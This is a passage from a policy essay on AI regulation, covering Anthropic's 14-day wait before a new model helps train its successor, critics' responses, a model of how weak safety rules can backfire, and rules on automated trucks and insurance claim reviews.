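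Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of how much pressure the company is under to keep up with its rivals. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work.

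The waiting period would bind more tightly as AI improves. While a new model waits, researchers carry on with the old one. If the new model would make their work *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days sets them back by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

days. A wait of 75 days costs 25 days if the new model makes research one and a half times as fast, and about 68 days if it makes research ten times as fast. Anthropic's 14 days would cost about 5 and 13. The wait would not stop anybody from selling the new model, though. An insurer could buy it at once and drop its reviews, and only the models after it would arrive later.

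Sacks calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are using regulation to keep out competitors. He argues, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that large labs can spread the fixed costs of assessments and audits over a single family of models, while companies that make many small custom models cannot. In September he had told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

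How far his objection holds depends on which models the law would cover. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, the most advanced ones, and a law limited to those would not cover most small custom models. If legislators included smaller models, start-ups would have good reason to complain. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, so there is pressure to include them.

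Other critics think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. He does support Amodei's conditions that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws and that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Unlike Sacks, Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability alone is not enough.

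According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI labs, and a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum. None of these measures is law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. The EU's AI Act is evidence for this, since the European Commission proposed it in 2021 and its last parts will apply in 2028.

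| Rule | As AI becomes more reliable | Main aim | Legal state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reliability scores | Loosens | Preventing accidents | Proposal |
| California's permits for driverless trucks | Loosens | Preventing accidents | In force since April 2026; union has sued |
| EU product liability for software | Loosens | Compensating and preventing accidents | Starts on 9 December 2026 |
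| EU duty of human oversight | Stays, but may need few people | Preventing accidents and protecting rights | Starts in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's rule on refusals of treatment | Stays, but may need fewer people | Preventing wrongful refusals | In force since 2025 |
| A person on board every heavy truck | Stays | Jobs and accidents | Vetoed in 2023 and 2024 |
| 60 days' notice of mass layoffs | Stays | Jobs | In force |
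| Tax on automation | Loosens, unless the tax exceeds the saving | Jobs | Proposal |
| Wait before a new model helps build the next | Tightens | Pace of AI development | Proposal; Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily |

### How a weak rule can backfire

Most of these rules apply to the company that puts AI to use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes how regulating that company can go wrong. In the paper, an AI company builds a general model and decides how much to spend on its safety and performance. A specialist then adapts the model for one industry and can improve it further, and the two share the revenue.

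In a version with safety alone, each point of safety brings in $1,000, which the two companies split equally, and a company that adds *x* points pays $10 × *x*². Each company earns the most by adding 25 points, so the product ends up with 50 points and each company earns $25,000 − $6,250 = $18,750.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to reach at least 40 points, which is below the 50 the product already has. The AI company now knows that the specialist must reach 40 without its help. If it adds nothing, it collects $20,000, half the revenue from 40 points, at no cost. That is more than $18,750, so it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. The specialist stops at 40, so the rule makes the product less safe.

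Requiring 60 points for the finished product, with 30 of them from the AI company, works much better. Each company adds 30 points and earns $30,000 − $9,000 = $21,000, so the product is safer and both companies earn more. Without the rule, each would add less, because it pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the resulting revenue.

Laufer and colleagues prove that when costs take this form and the companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, at least one weak rule backfires in their model. A rule backfires only if the safety level it requires is no higher than what the market would have delivered anyway, and never if it applies to the AI company alone. A real AI company sells to many industries and has a reputation to protect, so it would probably not stop all its safety work because of one rule for insurers.

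The result still matters for limits on errors, because a limit can become weak without anyone changing it. A maximum error rate of 5 per cent is demanding while the best agents get 10 per cent of claims wrong. Once agents would get only 2 per cent wrong even without a rule, the same limit becomes the sort of requirement that can backfire. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit and apply it to AI companies as well as insurers.

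### What the rules cost, and who can avoid them

Keeping people in a task that machines do more safely can lead to deaths. Waymo's figures roughly imply that replacing eight full-time taxi drivers prevents up to one injury crash a year. At that rate, a rule that kept 18,000 drivers at work in California would lead to up to 2,250 more injury crashes a year. Those figures come from city streets, so they are weak evidence about heavy trucks on motorways.

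Requiring a person on board a truck has a different drawback, because the machine still does the driving. Drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two fifths of the cost of running a US truck. A company that had to keep paying them might not automate, and if automated trucks turned out to be safer, the public would miss out on the added safety.

In office work, a required review mostly adds expense and delay. If every insurance claim needs a $10 review, customers pay for it through their premiums and wait longer. Many people would gladly accept that to get a doctor's judgement on cancer treatment, but most would probably rather be paid the same day for a freezer full of spoiled food.

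Companies can avoid some rules by running their first routes in the most permissive state. Aurora began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston a year before California allowed tests of autonomous heavy trucks in April 2026. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes several states now working on their own rules. Driverless trucks carrying freight to Los Angeles would still have to follow California's rules.

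Rules based on where the customer lives are harder to avoid. A legislature can require a human decision on every claim from its residents, wherever the insurer keeps its computers. It has much less control over where companies develop AI. Amodei's speed limit would bind American companies, which is why he also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and keep its export controls. Mowshowitz notes approvingly that Amodei believes the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If Amodei is wrong about the lead, a longer wait would be harder to defend.

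### Do the rules need the argument about alignment research?

The argument mostly does not strengthen the case for rules on deployment. If alignment researchers stopped work tomorrow, vendors would still fix most errors in routine work, perhaps a few weeks or months later. The insurer would then face the same decision about its handlers, and legislators the same decision about whether to interfere. A law to slow displacement makes sense if the lost work matters enough and the law protects it at a tolerable cost. Neither condition depends on who fixed the errors. The case for rules against accidents depends on the argument even less, because those rules matter most if AI stays unreliable.

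The argument affects how to justify a rule. Supporters of California's health law can say that a doctor catches the software's mistakes, or that patients are entitled to a decision from someone who can answer for it. If the software becomes more accurate than the doctor, the first justification becomes a reason for repeal. People who want the rule to last should therefore rely on the patient's entitlement from the start, and accept that they may have to defend it against evidence that the software makes better decisions without a doctor.

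A worried researcher who withheld a fix for overselling might protect the handlers for three weeks. A 60-day notice period that covered small offices would protect them for almost three times as long without giving up the fix. For routine work, then, anyone who accepts the argument has more reason to support such rules than to avoid the research.

Alignment research could bring forward the automation of hard-to-check work by a year or more, and legislators who waited for the first signs of job displacement would probably start too late. Alignment research also bears more directly on the case for rules when the concern is the pace of AI development. If danger does hold companies back, a partial success in alignment would make them less cautious, perhaps before that was justified. A legally required waiting period would still apply to them, however cautious they were.
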